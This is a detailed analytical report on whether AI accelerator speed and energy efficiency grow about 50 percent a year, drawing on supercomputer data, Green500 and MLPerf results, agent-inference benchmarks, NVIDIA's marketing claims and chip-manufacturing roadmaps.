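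### Why speed per chip grew faster than efficiency

The difference comes from site power per chip, which rose about 19 percent a year (1.6 / 1.34 ≈ 1.19).

Most of this growth probably comes from H100s replacing V100s. V100s provided over 90 percent of the installed speed in Pilz and colleagues' data from 2019 to 2021, and H100s provided more than half by July 2024. An H100 is 7.9 times as fast as a V100 in 16-bit arithmetic and has 2.3 times the TDP, so it is 3.4 times as efficient. Spread over 4.3 years, those gains come to 62 percent a year in speed and 33 percent in efficiency, almost exactly the rates for the supercomputers.

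However, NVIDIA released the two chips 5.25 years apart, and over that period the gains come to only 48 and 26 percent a year. The installed chips improved faster because operators reduced the lag between a chip's release and its widespread use. In 2020, most of the computing power in the largest machines came from a three-year-old design, while in mid-2024 most came from one less than two years old. This source of growth is limited because operators can't install a chip before its release.

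The confidence intervals support the claim of 50 percent annual growth for speed per chip, where 50 percent is the bottom of the interval, but contradict it for energy efficiency, where the top is 43 percent.

Dividing growth in total speed by growth in power gives efficiency growth of 25 percent a year (2.5 / 2.0). This is lower than 34 percent partly because of rounding and perhaps because Pilz and colleagues could not find the TDP of every chip. The 34 percent is the better estimate because it comes from the efficiency of each machine, so differences in machine size do not make it less precise.

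The intervals are probably too narrow, because the 57 machines mostly use three generations of NVIDIA chips. The trend also leaves out the gain from moving to 8-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues kept to 16-bit arithmetic because developers rarely report their training format and it was unclear when 8-bit training became common.

### The Green500 list

The Green500 ranks TOP500 machines by energy efficiency. Operators run High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations in FP64, and divide the speed it reaches by the power it draws. The Green500 therefore includes measured speed and power, which the AI supercomputer data lacks.

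| List | Most efficient machine | GFLOPS per watt | Annual growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | Shoubu, Japan | 7.03 | – |
| Late 2023 | Henri, United States | 65.39 | 31% |
| November 2024 | JEDI, Germany | 72.7 | 11% |
| November 2025 | KAIROS, France | 73.28 | 0.8% |
| November 2026 | KAIROS, France | 73.28 | 0% |

From mid-2015 to November 2026, the top value grew about 23 percent a year. It grew faster in the ten years to November 2024, rising 30 percent a year from a starting value of 5.27. JEDI, a test machine for a larger German supercomputer, held first place at the end of that period, according to TOP500 (2024).

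Efficiency has barely improved since. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, took first place on the November 2025 list with 73.28 GFLOPS per watt (TOP500, 2025) and kept it in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that none of the ten most efficient machines changed position in November.

One reason is that public laboratories are installing few new machines. In its November announcement, TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems among the 500, the fewest ever. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), TOP500 blames the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard to get, rather than slower technical progress.

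This explanation seems right about the shortage, but it leaves out a change in the chips. Eight of the ten most efficient machines use GPUs from NVIDIA's Hopper generation of 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's FP64 speed peaked with that generation and has fallen since, so a laboratory that bought the newest NVIDIA chips would be unlikely to take first place. A new record is more likely to come from AMD's chips, and two machines with AMD's MI300A are already in the top ten.

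The top value is also a best case. TOP500 notes that smaller machines have a slight advantage over larger ones of the same design, and KAIROS is so small that it ranked 446th in speed in June 2026. Dividing its listed speed by its listed power gives 66 GFLOPS per watt, compared with 73 in the efficiency ranking. For Capella, a larger German machine, the same calculation gives 54 instead of 68. The efficiency ranking presumably uses separate runs that operators tuned for efficiency. If operators have always done this, it has little effect on the growth rate.

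### Why FP64 results say little about AI formats

AI developers rarely use FP64, and a chip's FP64 speed is a poor guide to its speed in shorter formats. In a second benchmark, HPL-MxP, the machine again solves a large set of linear equations, but it does most of the arithmetic in shorter formats and then corrects the answer to FP64 accuracy. The table shows how much the two benchmarks' results differ for five machines, using data from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). One exaFLOPS is a million TFLOPS.

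| Machine | Processors | FP64 speed (exaFLOPS) | Mixed-precision speed (exaFLOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | Chinese CPUs | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |
| JUPITER Booster | NVIDIA GH200 | 1.000 | 7.92 | 7.9 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1.742 | 16.7 | 9.6 |
| ABCI 3.0 | NVIDIA H200 | 0.145 | 2.37 | 16.4 |
| CHIE-4 | NVIDIA B200 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 |

LineShine is the fastest machine in the world in FP64, but it ranks fourth in mixed precision because it has no accelerators. It is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 in FP64 but only 2.4 times as fast in mixed precision.

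This ratio varies nearly sevenfold between machines and is highest for the newest NVIDIA chip in the table, so FP64 efficiency is not a good guide to growth in AI efficiency. As NVIDIA moves chip space from FP64 to shorter formats, the Green500 increasingly understates progress in AI arithmetic. In the two years when the top of the list stood still, buyers of NVIDIA's chips could get 1.6 times as much 16-bit speed per watt by moving from the H100 to the B200.

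The ratios are too rough to use for correcting the Green500 figures. JUPITER Booster and ABCI 3.0 both use Hopper GPUs, but one ratio is twice the other, so the ratio must depend on a machine's size and tuning as well as its chips. The HPL-MxP results also don't include power measurements.

Pilz and colleagues note that their 34 percent a year is close to the 31 percent a year for the most efficient TOP500 machines from 2013 to 2023. This similarity adds little support for either rate as a measure of AI efficiency, because the two series use different number formats and have since diverged.

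### Performance per dollar of chips sold

The published figure closest to 50 percent is for computing performance per dollar. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this measure grew 49 percent a year after inflation from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

#### The measure of performance

Epoch AI compares chips that use different number formats by their Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100 does 989.5 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. Multiplying the first by 16 and the second by 8 gives about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second in both cases, so running twice as fast on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's TPP.

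A chip's TPP rises at lower precision if halving the precision more than doubles the speed. The B300 has a TPP of 36,000 trillion in FP16 and 56,000 trillion in FP4. Epoch AI appears to use the FP4 figure, because it puts the GB300, the rack version of this chip, at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. The B300's TPP is 167 times the P100's in FP4 but only 107 times in FP16.

This choice affects the trend substantially. Counting the GB300 at two-thirds of its FP4 performance, which is about what its FP8 speed would give, would lower the growth rate fitted to Epoch AI's published data from 49 percent a year to about 40.

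#### Sales weighting

Epoch AI estimated how many of each of 24 chips the makers sold in every quarter, and at what price. It then calculated:

performance per dollar = total TPP of all chips sold ÷ total spending on them

Each chip counts toward the average in proportion to the money spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32 billion on GB300s, which offered 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and $1.6 billion on Google's TPU v6e, which offered 5.88 times that of an H100. The average over all $60 billion of spending was 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. It would have been 2.96 times if the six product groups in Epoch AI's table had counted equally.

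This avoids the main weakness of Epoch AI's trends for individual chips, which is that they count every chip equally. Dividing the total by the number of chips sold instead of by dollars could test the claim about speed.

#### Flat growth, then a jump

The averages below follow from Epoch AI's figures for each product group.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Share of spending on Blackwell chips |
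|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q1 2024 | 0.94 | 0% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.33 | 79% |

According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A log-linear fit, which assumes a constant growth rate, gives 49 percent a year, while comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent.

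The interval of 36 to 66 percent probably understates the uncertainty, because it comes from resampling twelve quarters that contain only one change of chip generation. That change was nearly complete by the end of 2025, and performance per dollar rose less than 3 percent in the final quarter. Further growth depends on the price and speed of the next generation, which the series does not yet cover.

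#### Why the figure supports neither claim

Performance per dollar can rise even when chips do not improve. The H100 offered 25 percent more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, with the same speed and power draw, because its price had fallen from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation had lowered the value of the dollar.

Performance per dollar can also rise because buyers switch to different chips. Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturers, while NVIDIA's prices include its large profit margin. If spending moved from NVIDIA's chips to Google's TPUs, the figure would rise even if no chip's performance or price changed.

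The series therefore gives no direct evidence that chips become 50 percent faster each year. It gives no evidence at all about energy efficiency, because the calculation does not include power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, lists the number as "Chip performance per dollar", and a forecaster who overlooks the last two words would mistake it for the growth rate of chip performance itself.

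The 49 percent figure is high compared with the longer record, even as a measure of cost. In the leading supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied, total speed grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so 16-bit speed per dollar rose about 32 percent a year from 2019 to early 2025. The costs include servers and networking as well as chips, and the data end before Blackwell machines became common.

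## Measured workloads

On real workloads, AI chips' output per watt can grow much faster or much more slowly than their peak speed per watt. NVIDIA claims that its 2025 Blackwell Ultra chips produce up to 50 times as much text per megawatt as its 2022 Hopper chips. In a standard benchmark, Blackwell Ultra delivered only 2 to 10 percent more output per watt on most language models than the Blackwell chips of a year earlier.

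All these figures are for inference. Training has no user waiting for an answer, so the speed requirements that inflate many inference results don't apply to it.

### Why real output and peak speed diverge

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) divides inference into two stages. In prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel, which takes a lot of arithmetic, so this stage depends mostly on TFLOPS. In decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time and reread the model's weights from memory for each one, so this stage depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

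Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 GB at four bits each, and the rack can read 576 TB per second, so each decoding step takes at least:

500 GB ÷ 576,000 GB per second = 0.87 milliseconds

Reading the weights takes as long for one user as for hundreds, so operators serve many users in the same step. Each extra user adds some work because the chips must also read that user's KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far. The cache is about 0.28 GB for a conversation of about 8,500 tokens.

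No system reaches these limits. Epoch AI fitted its calculations to 111 real runs of an earlier Kimi model and estimated that the chips achieved about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth. The 30 percent figure also accounts for time spent moving data between chips. A GB300 rack has 50 percent more FP4 speed than a GB200 rack but the same memory bandwidth, so the extra speed does little to make decoding faster.

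#### Memory size

Adding memory can increase output more than proportionally, because the model's weights take up a fixed amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, has about 1.6 trillion weights, or roughly 800 GB at four bits each. A server with eight B200s has 1,440 GB of memory, which leaves 640 GB for users' KV caches. A server with eight B300s has 2,160 GB, which leaves 1,360 GB, about twice as much cache space from 50 percent more memory.

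In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested the two servers and found almost exactly this. The B200 server could cache about 22 million tokens, and the B300 server about 43 million.

#### Links between chips

Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra Pushes Agentic AI Performance to New Heights* explains that Hopper servers link eight chips at full speed, while Blackwell racks link 72. Nine Hopper servers each need their own copy of the model's weights and have to read it at every step. A Blackwell rack has the same number of chips but can share one copy, which frees memory and bandwidth for users.

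Fast links also let operators run prefill and decoding on different chips. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut*, this technique helped raise performance per chip by nearly 50 percent in GB200 racks.

#### Speed requirements

Benchmarks usually count how many users a system can serve at some minimum speed, and the choice of minimum can greatly change the result. Suppose an old system reads 30 TB per second from memory and a new one reads 60. Both run a model with 500 GB of weights, and memory bandwidth is the only limit. At a minimum of 50 tokens per second, the old system can read 600 GB per step, which leaves 100 GB for the users' caches after reading the weights. The new system can read 1,200 GB, which leaves 700 GB.

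| Required tokens per second for each user | Left for users, old system | Left for users, new system | Users served, new ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 GB | 2,500 GB | 2.5 |
| 40 | 250 GB | 1,000 GB | 4 |
| 50 | 100 GB | 700 GB | 7 |
| 60 | 0 GB | 500 GB | No limit |

The new hardware is exactly twice as fast in every row. The measured advantage grows because the old system approaches the speed at which it can't serve any users.

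#### Software

Better software can raise the output of chips that customers already own. Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that NVIDIA increased Blackwell Ultra's output on one test by up to 2.7 times in six months without changing the hardware. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that software made GB200 racks up to five times as fast in four months for work that needs fast responses.

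### Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra in MLPerf

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. In its inference tests, companies run the same models on the same data and must reach a set accuracy. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a results page on its Chinese developer site, lists results for several models on both Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips. Dividing each result by the number of chips and comparing the two gives the gain per chip. The page doesn't list power use, so the last column uses TDP.

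| Model | Chips compared | Gain per chip | Gain per watt of TDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | B200 to B300 | 20% | 9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB200 to GB300 | 28% | 10% |
| gpt-oss 120B | B200 to B300 | 20% | 9% |
| gpt-oss 120B | GB200 to GB300 | 19% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GB200 to GB300 | 26% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | B200 to B300 | −1% | −10% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | GB200 to GB300 | 39% | 19% |

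Peak FP4 speed per watt rose 41 percent from the B200 to the B300 and 29 percent between the rack versions. Measured output rose much less in every case. The two racks have equal memory bandwidth, which probably explains part of the gap.

The DeepSeek and Llama rows are the best comparisons, because the B200 and B300 both ran NVIDIA's TensorRT software. For the other two models, the chips ran different software. MLPerf sets an accuracy target but doesn't specify a number format, so companies can use formats with fewer bits wherever the model still meets the target.

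This is good evidence that peak FP4 figures overstated progress between these two chips, but weak evidence about the longer trend, because Blackwell Ultra is a revision of an existing design.

### AgentPerf

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks in many steps, using tools such as a code compiler. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once. The company recorded agents as they fixed problems in public code, and the benchmark replays those sessions.

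A session can have up to 200 turns, and each request contains between 5,000 and 131,000 tokens, averaging about 27,000. The agents' tool calls are simulated delays, so CPU speed has little effect on the result. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses its targets, then searches for the highest number at which it meets them. At the lowest service level for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three-quarters of requests must get at least 20 tokens per second, and 95 percent must get their first token within 10 seconds.

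Artificial Analysis divides the number of agents by the power that the GPUs and their memory draw during the test. This is better than using TDP, though it leaves out CPUs, networking and cooling.

NVIDIA published these results for its own chips. The power row follows from the first two rows.

| | H200 | GB300 | GB300 ÷ H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 | 41 |
| Agents per megawatt | 2,600 | 61,400 | 24 |
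| Measured power per chip | about 540 W | about 940 W | 1.7 |
| TDP | 700 W | 1,400 W | 2.0 |

NVIDIA advertises the result as "up to 20x" more agents per megawatt, slightly less than its table implies. The table is for a target of 30 tokens per second, a level that Artificial Analysis does not list, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test.

#### Measured power and TDP

The H200 drew about 77 percent of its TDP and the GB300 about 67 percent. One likely reason is that a chip's arithmetic units use less power while they wait for data from memory. Both percentages are approximate because NVIDIA rounded the figures used to calculate them.

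Using TDP instead of measured power would have reduced the GB300's advantage from 24 times to about 21 times. Over the three years between the Hopper and Blackwell Ultra generations, that difference is about 5 percent a year, which is enough to affect a precise estimate of efficiency growth but explains almost none of the 24-fold gain.

#### Why the gain is so large

The gain is many times larger than the improvement in any of the chips' specifications. A server with eight H200s could support only about 11 agents, so it was probably close to its limits on this model, like the old system in the lower rows of the worked example. The GB300s also had more memory, links between 72 chips and hardware for FP4, which the H200s lack.

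NVIDIA tuned the GB300 system's software itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system without NVIDIA's help. Artificial Analysis warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement as a result. The two systems were compared on the same model and at the same service level, but they differed in number format, software and size.

### AgentX

The AgentX benchmark (August 2026), by Quilici and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, tests similar work with much longer conversations. It replays 393 sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis reports that the sessions contain 135,282 requests, with up to about a million tokens of context. In the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Most of the input is text that the system has already processed, so the result depends heavily on whether the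 KV caches fit in memory.

The H200's performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro depended heavily on the number of simultaneous users. It was competitive with the B200 when there were few users, but fell far behind when there were many, because it ran out of fast memory and had to keep caches in slower memory. On another model, Qwen3.5, the B300 running in FP4 delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

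Software changed some of the rankings within weeks. AMD's MI355X matched the B200 on one measure of performance per dollar until 21 August, when an update to vLLM, a free inference program, put the B200 ahead. Hopper chips did badly on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Quilici and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's size and partly to software that developers had not optimised for Hopper.

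New hardware didn't always help. On the model MiniMax M3, ordinary B200 and B300 servers gave better value than the 72-chip racks, whose software had trouble sending each conversation to the chips that already held its cache. In one GB200 setup, the caches supplied only 29 percent of the earlier text, compared with a theoretical 96 percent, and the chips had to process the rest again.

AgentX holds the models and recorded sessions constant, but the chips run different software and number formats. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* notes that faster systems also complete more requests and can have a slightly different mix of work. The main results are per dollar, so they don't directly test the claim about energy efficiency.

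### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI instead calculated what each chip should be able to do. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. The Russian technology site iXBT described the method and results in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*.

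By this measure, one GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, and one chip of the next generation, Vera Rubin, will have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. Per watt of TDP, the GB300 has 4 times the capacity of the H200, and Vera Rubin will have about 34 percent more than the GB300 (2.2 × 1,400 / 2,300 = 1.34).

In a real test with Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the throughput that the index predicted. This alone doesn't undermine the ratios between chips, which would stay the same if every chip fell short by half. But AgentPerf and AgentX suggest that the shortfall varies with the software, and developers often give older chips less attention.

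The index leaves software out, so it avoids that problem and is a better guide than AgentPerf to how much the hardware improved, though not to the performance a buyer would get on a given day.

Epoch AI also applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold, while total 8-bit speed rose 2.6-fold. Most of that growth came from selling more chips, so 4.6 is not a rate of improvement per chip. But the comparison does show that peak speed can be a poor guide to inference capacity. By mid-2026, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips made up half of the world's peak AI computing speed but about 73 percent of its capacity for agents.

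### NVIDIA's per-megawatt claims

#### Fifty times Hopper

The claim of "up to 50x" compares GB300 racks with Hopper systems on a single model, DeepSeek-R1. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, NVIDIA attributes the gain to new software and new hardware combined, and cites data from SemiAnalysis. The newer system also had the advantage of using FP4 and linking 72 chips instead of eight.

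The gain is much smaller on a smaller model. On Llama 3.3 70B, each B200 produced four times as much text as an H200 at 50 tokens per second per user, according to Tech Edition (2025). That is about 2.8 times as much per watt of TDP. At eight bits each, Llama's 70 billion weights take up 70 GB and fit easily in the memory of one H200, so neither memory size nor slow links limited the older chip. The fourfold gain probably still includes some benefit from FP4, though.

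#### Ten times Blackwell

NVIDIA also claims that Vera Rubin delivers up to 10 times as much output per megawatt as Blackwell, and it now has a supporting result from MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of agent workloads that measures both output and responsiveness. NVIDIA (2026) reports these results for the model Kimi K3, with each user required to receive an average of at least 50 tokens per second. MLCommons had not yet verified the Vera Rubin result.

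| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous queries | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 |

The last row gives a ratio of 11, but the GB300 system was handling just one query per chip, while Vera Rubin was handling 32. The minimum of 50 tokens per second was evidently close to the GB300 system's top speed with such a large model. At a lower minimum, it could have served more users, and the ratio would probably have been smaller. The result is useful to a company that needs this speed from this model, but it doesn't mean that Vera Rubin's hardware is 11 times as efficient.

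Some of the saving on site comes from cooling. NVIDIA puts PUE, the ratio of a site's total power to its computers' power, at 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin. That change alone gives a datacenter 14 percent more computing power from the same electricity supply. Since PUE can't fall below 1, lowering it further can add at most another 10 percent.

#### A million times in six generations

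NVIDIA's largest claim is that inference output per megawatt rose a millionfold over six generations of its chips. It doesn't name the model, the number format or the years covered. A millionfold gain over the five steps between six generations would be an average of 16-fold per step. By comparison, NVIDIA's Bill Dally described a thousandfold gain in inference speed over ten years, even counting shorter number formats and sparsity.

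The earliest chips had too little memory to run a large modern model efficiently, if at all. Any comparison with them on such a model mostly reflects how poorly suited they were to work that did not exist when NVIDIA designed them, so the claim can't be used to estimate an annual rate.

### Why one jump is not a growth rate

The annual rates implied by these gains differ too much to all describe the same hardware trend. The table spreads each gain evenly over the time since the Hopper generation of 2022, which is two years for the B200 and three for the GB300. The gains are per watt of TDP, except for AgentPerf and NVIDIA's own claim.

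| Comparison with Hopper | Gain per watt | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, peak speed in FP8 | 1.3 times | 8% |
| B200, Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8 times | 67% |
| GB300 in FP4, Hopper in FP8, peak speed | 3.8 times | 56% |
| GB300, Inference Performance Index | 4 times | 59% |
| GB300, AgentPerf | 24 times | about 190% |
| GB300, NVIDIA's claim for DeepSeek-R1 | up to 50 times | about 270% |

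The three rates between 56 and 67 percent are weak support for the 50 percent claim, because each spans only one change of generation, and that change included the arrival of FP4. If the index's 59 percent rate had continued, the step from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, roughly a year later, would have brought a gain of about 59 percent. The gain per watt in the index is 34 percent. AgentPerf's rate is even less plausible as a trend, since it would make chips nearly 40,000 times as efficient within ten years.

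The large gains also depended heavily on one-time changes. NVIDIA went from eight linked chips to 72 and from FP8 to FP4, and large models that had barely fitted on the old systems now had memory to spare. Future chips may improve on all of these, but each model can go from barely running to running comfortably only once.

Software gains show the problem most clearly. Kim reports a 2.7-fold improvement in six months on unchanged chips, which would be more than sevenfold a year. Measuring the trend in hardware efficiency would require results from several generations of chips running the same model, with equally well-tuned software, measured power and a range of required speeds. None of these benchmarks yet provides all of that.

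## What another decade at 50 percent would require

Growth of 50 percent a year for ten years would make chips about 58 times as fast and 58 times as energy-efficient. Chip makers could plausibly reach that speed by putting much more silicon in each package and letting it draw several times as much power. Reaching that efficiency would be harder, because it would take nearly the best plausible result from every known source of improvement, including a complete move to 4-bit arithmetic.

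NVIDIA's B300 shows the size of the task. A femtojoule (fJ) is a quadrillionth of a joule.

| | B300 in 2025 | Top chip of 2035 at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dense FP16 speed | 2,250 TFLOPS | about 130,000 TFLOPS |
| FP16 speed per watt | 2.05 TFLOPS | 118 TFLOPS |
| Energy per FP16 operation | 490 fJ | 8.5 fJ |

### More power per chip

If efficiency grows only 34 percent a year, the rate for the leading AI supercomputers, chips need 12 percent more power each year for their speed to grow 50 percent (1.5 / 1.34 = 1.12). That triples power per chip in a decade. The table also includes the rates for NVIDIA's top chips in FP8 since 2022 (28 percent) and in FP16 since 2017 (22 percent).

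| Annual growth in efficiency | Annual growth in power needed | Power after ten years | Starting from the B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | × 1 | 1,100 W |
| 34% | 12% | × 3.1 | 3,400 W |
| 28% | 17% | × 4.9 | 5,400 W |
| 22% | 23% | × 7.9 | 8,700 W |

An 8,700-watt chip would continue the recent trend. The power of NVIDIA's top chip also grew 23 percent a year between 2016 and 2026, from the P100's 300 watts to Rubin's 2,300.

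Racks would have to power and cool such chips. A rack of 72 chips at 8,700 watts each would need about 630 kilowatts for the chips alone, and at least one maker plans for racks that draw this much. In *Advancing Data Center Sustainability*, AMD expects two of its 2030 racks to do the work of 570 racks from 2024 with a twentieth of the electricity. Each new rack would therefore draw about 14 times as much power as an old one, and TechRadar's *Same compute, fewer resources* gives the same ratio. AMD's example is a two-week training run that uses 9.0 gigawatt-hours on the old racks and 0.45 on the new ones, which works out to 47 kilowatts per rack in 2024 and 670 in 2030.

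Limits on power per chip probably won't stop chip speed from growing 50 percent a year, at least for a few more generations. But raising power per chip doesn't help a developer whose electricity supply is fixed.

### Manufacturing processes

TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's and AMD's top chips, publishes targets for each new manufacturing process. Its 2 nm process, N2, was due to enter volume production in late 2025, according to TSMC (2025). The next full generation is A14, named after 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm, though these names no longer correspond to any particular dimension on the chip.

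| Process | Planned production | Improvement TSMC states |
|---|---|---|
| N2U | 2028 | 8–10% less power than N2P, another version of N2 |
| A14 | 2028 | Up to 30% less power than N2, over 20% more logic in the same area |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |

The 30 percent saving assumes that the chip runs at the same speed. A designer can instead take up to 15 percent more speed at the same power, but can't have both in full. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026) notes that TSMC repeated its A14 figures this year. Another process, A16, has slipped from late 2026 to 2027.

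A chip that needs 30 percent less power for the same work is 1.43 times as efficient (1 / 0.7). N2 and A14 are about three years apart, so the gain is 13 percent a year. Growth of 50 percent a year would multiply efficiency by 3.4 in the same three years. If every later generation matched A14's best case, manufacturing would improve efficiency about 3.3-fold in a decade. This estimate may be slightly high, since NVIDIA's Bill Dally attributed only a 2.5-fold gain in speed to manufacturing over the ten years to 2022.

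A new manufacturing process is unlikely to bring unexpected gains before the early 2030s. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that it takes five to seven years to develop a generation like A14 and bring it to high-volume production, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that TSMC does not plan to use High-NA EUV, the newest machines for printing finer patterns, before 2030.

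IBM has shown a more radical design, which stacks transistors on top of each other. TechTarget's *Qualcomm, OpenAI, IBM target AI infrastructure efficiency* reports that IBM claims twice the density of its 2 nm chip and 70 percent better energy efficiency. IBM doesn't expect mass production before 2030, and Stephen Sopko, an analyst at HyperFrame Research, considers even that date aggressive. His doubt seems reasonable, because IBM presented its 2 nm design in 2021 and the chips are only now entering volume production. A 70 percent improvement equals about 16 months of growth at 50 percent a year.

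### Larger packages and stacking

Smaller transistors will also contribute much less to speed than they used to. If each generation fits 20 percent more logic into the same area every three years, a die of fixed size will hold 1.8 times as much logic after ten years. From the V100 to Blackwell, NVIDIA gained a factor of 1.24 from faster clocks and 1.6 from more arithmetic per transistor. If it repeated both gains, each die would be about 3.6 times as fast in FP16.

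The other factor of 16 would have to come from more silicon. The chip of 2035 would need about 32 dies, compared with the B300's two. A buyer who moved from FP16 to FP4 in the meantime would need only about five, because the B300 is already 6.2 times as fast in FP4.

A model of future accelerators implies a similar demand for silicon. In *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, Yu and Wentzlaff (2026) simulated accelerators over eight further process generations, from 3 nm to A1.8. To keep performance growing as it has in the past, chip area would have to increase at least 78-fold and manufacturing cost at least 117-fold. At two to three years per generation, that would take 16 to 24 years. If area grew by the same factor each generation, a decade would require 6 to 15 times as much area.

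Packages can't spread outward indefinitely, so makers also stack dies. Stacking shortens the wires between them, which saves energy, but all the layers have to shed heat through the same surface. Yu and Wentzlaff find that with a limited number of layers, power density levels off and liquid cooling can keep all of the silicon in use.

That makes cost the more serious obstacle. In their model, cost rises 1.5 times as fast as area, so the extra silicon gets more expensive per square millimetre. A larger package can still make a chip faster, but the added speed probably won't be cheap.

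### The energy of moving data

Much of a chip's energy goes into moving numbers to the arithmetic units. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives rough figures for the energy of each step. Its figures for moving data are per bit, so the table multiplies them by 16 to give the energy for one FP16 number.

| Step | Energy | Equivalent in FP16 operations |
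|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | 150 fJ | 1 |
| Moving an FP16 number across the chip | 9,600 fJ | 64 |
| Reading an FP16 number from memory | 80,000 fJ | about 530 |

This is practical only because matrix multiplication uses each number many times. Even so, an H100 at full speed and full power uses about 710 fJ for each FP16 operation, nearly five times the energy of the arithmetic itself. If the arithmetic took no energy and everything else stayed the same, the H100 would be only about 1.3 times as efficient. This estimate is crude because the two figures come from different sources, but it suggests that better arithmetic units alone can't produce a 58-fold gain.

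HBM adds a demand of its own. A Blackwell chip can read 8 TB per second. At 5,000 fJ per bit, the figure in Ho and colleagues' table for ordinary memory, that takes:

64 trillion bits per second × 5,000 fJ = 320 watts

The estimated 320 watts for reading memory at full speed is 29 percent of the B300's TDP. HBM probably needs less energy per bit than ordinary memory, so the true share may be smaller. The larger concern is that memory bandwidth on NVIDIA's top chips has grown 29.6 percent a year. If that continues, bandwidth will grow 13-fold in a decade, and reading memory at full speed will take about 4,300 watts by 2035 unless the energy per bit falls. To hold it at 320 watts, engineers would have to reduce the energy per bit 13-fold.

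AMD's newest chip shows how memory bandwidth can lag behind arithmetic speed. According to TechRadar, the MI455X of 2026 has 7.7 times the arithmetic speed of the MI300X, apparently measured in FP8 on both chips, and 4.4 times the memory bandwidth. It also uses three times the power. Arithmetic per watt therefore rose 2.6-fold, but bandwidth per watt rose only 1.5-fold.

### Number formats below FP4

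Halving the number of bits halves the data to be moved and cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter.

Chip makers have nearly used up the savings from using fewer bits per number. A 2-bit format could distinguish only four values, and a 1-bit format two. Shared scale factors help, but they add half a bit per number in NVIDIA's FP4 format, for a total of 4.5. A 2-bit version would take 2.5 bits, so the data would shrink 1.8-fold instead of twofold. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that makers can keep cutting bits, which seems right as a default assumption for training. A 2-bit format seems more plausible for some inference, but it would bring a single gain of about twofold.

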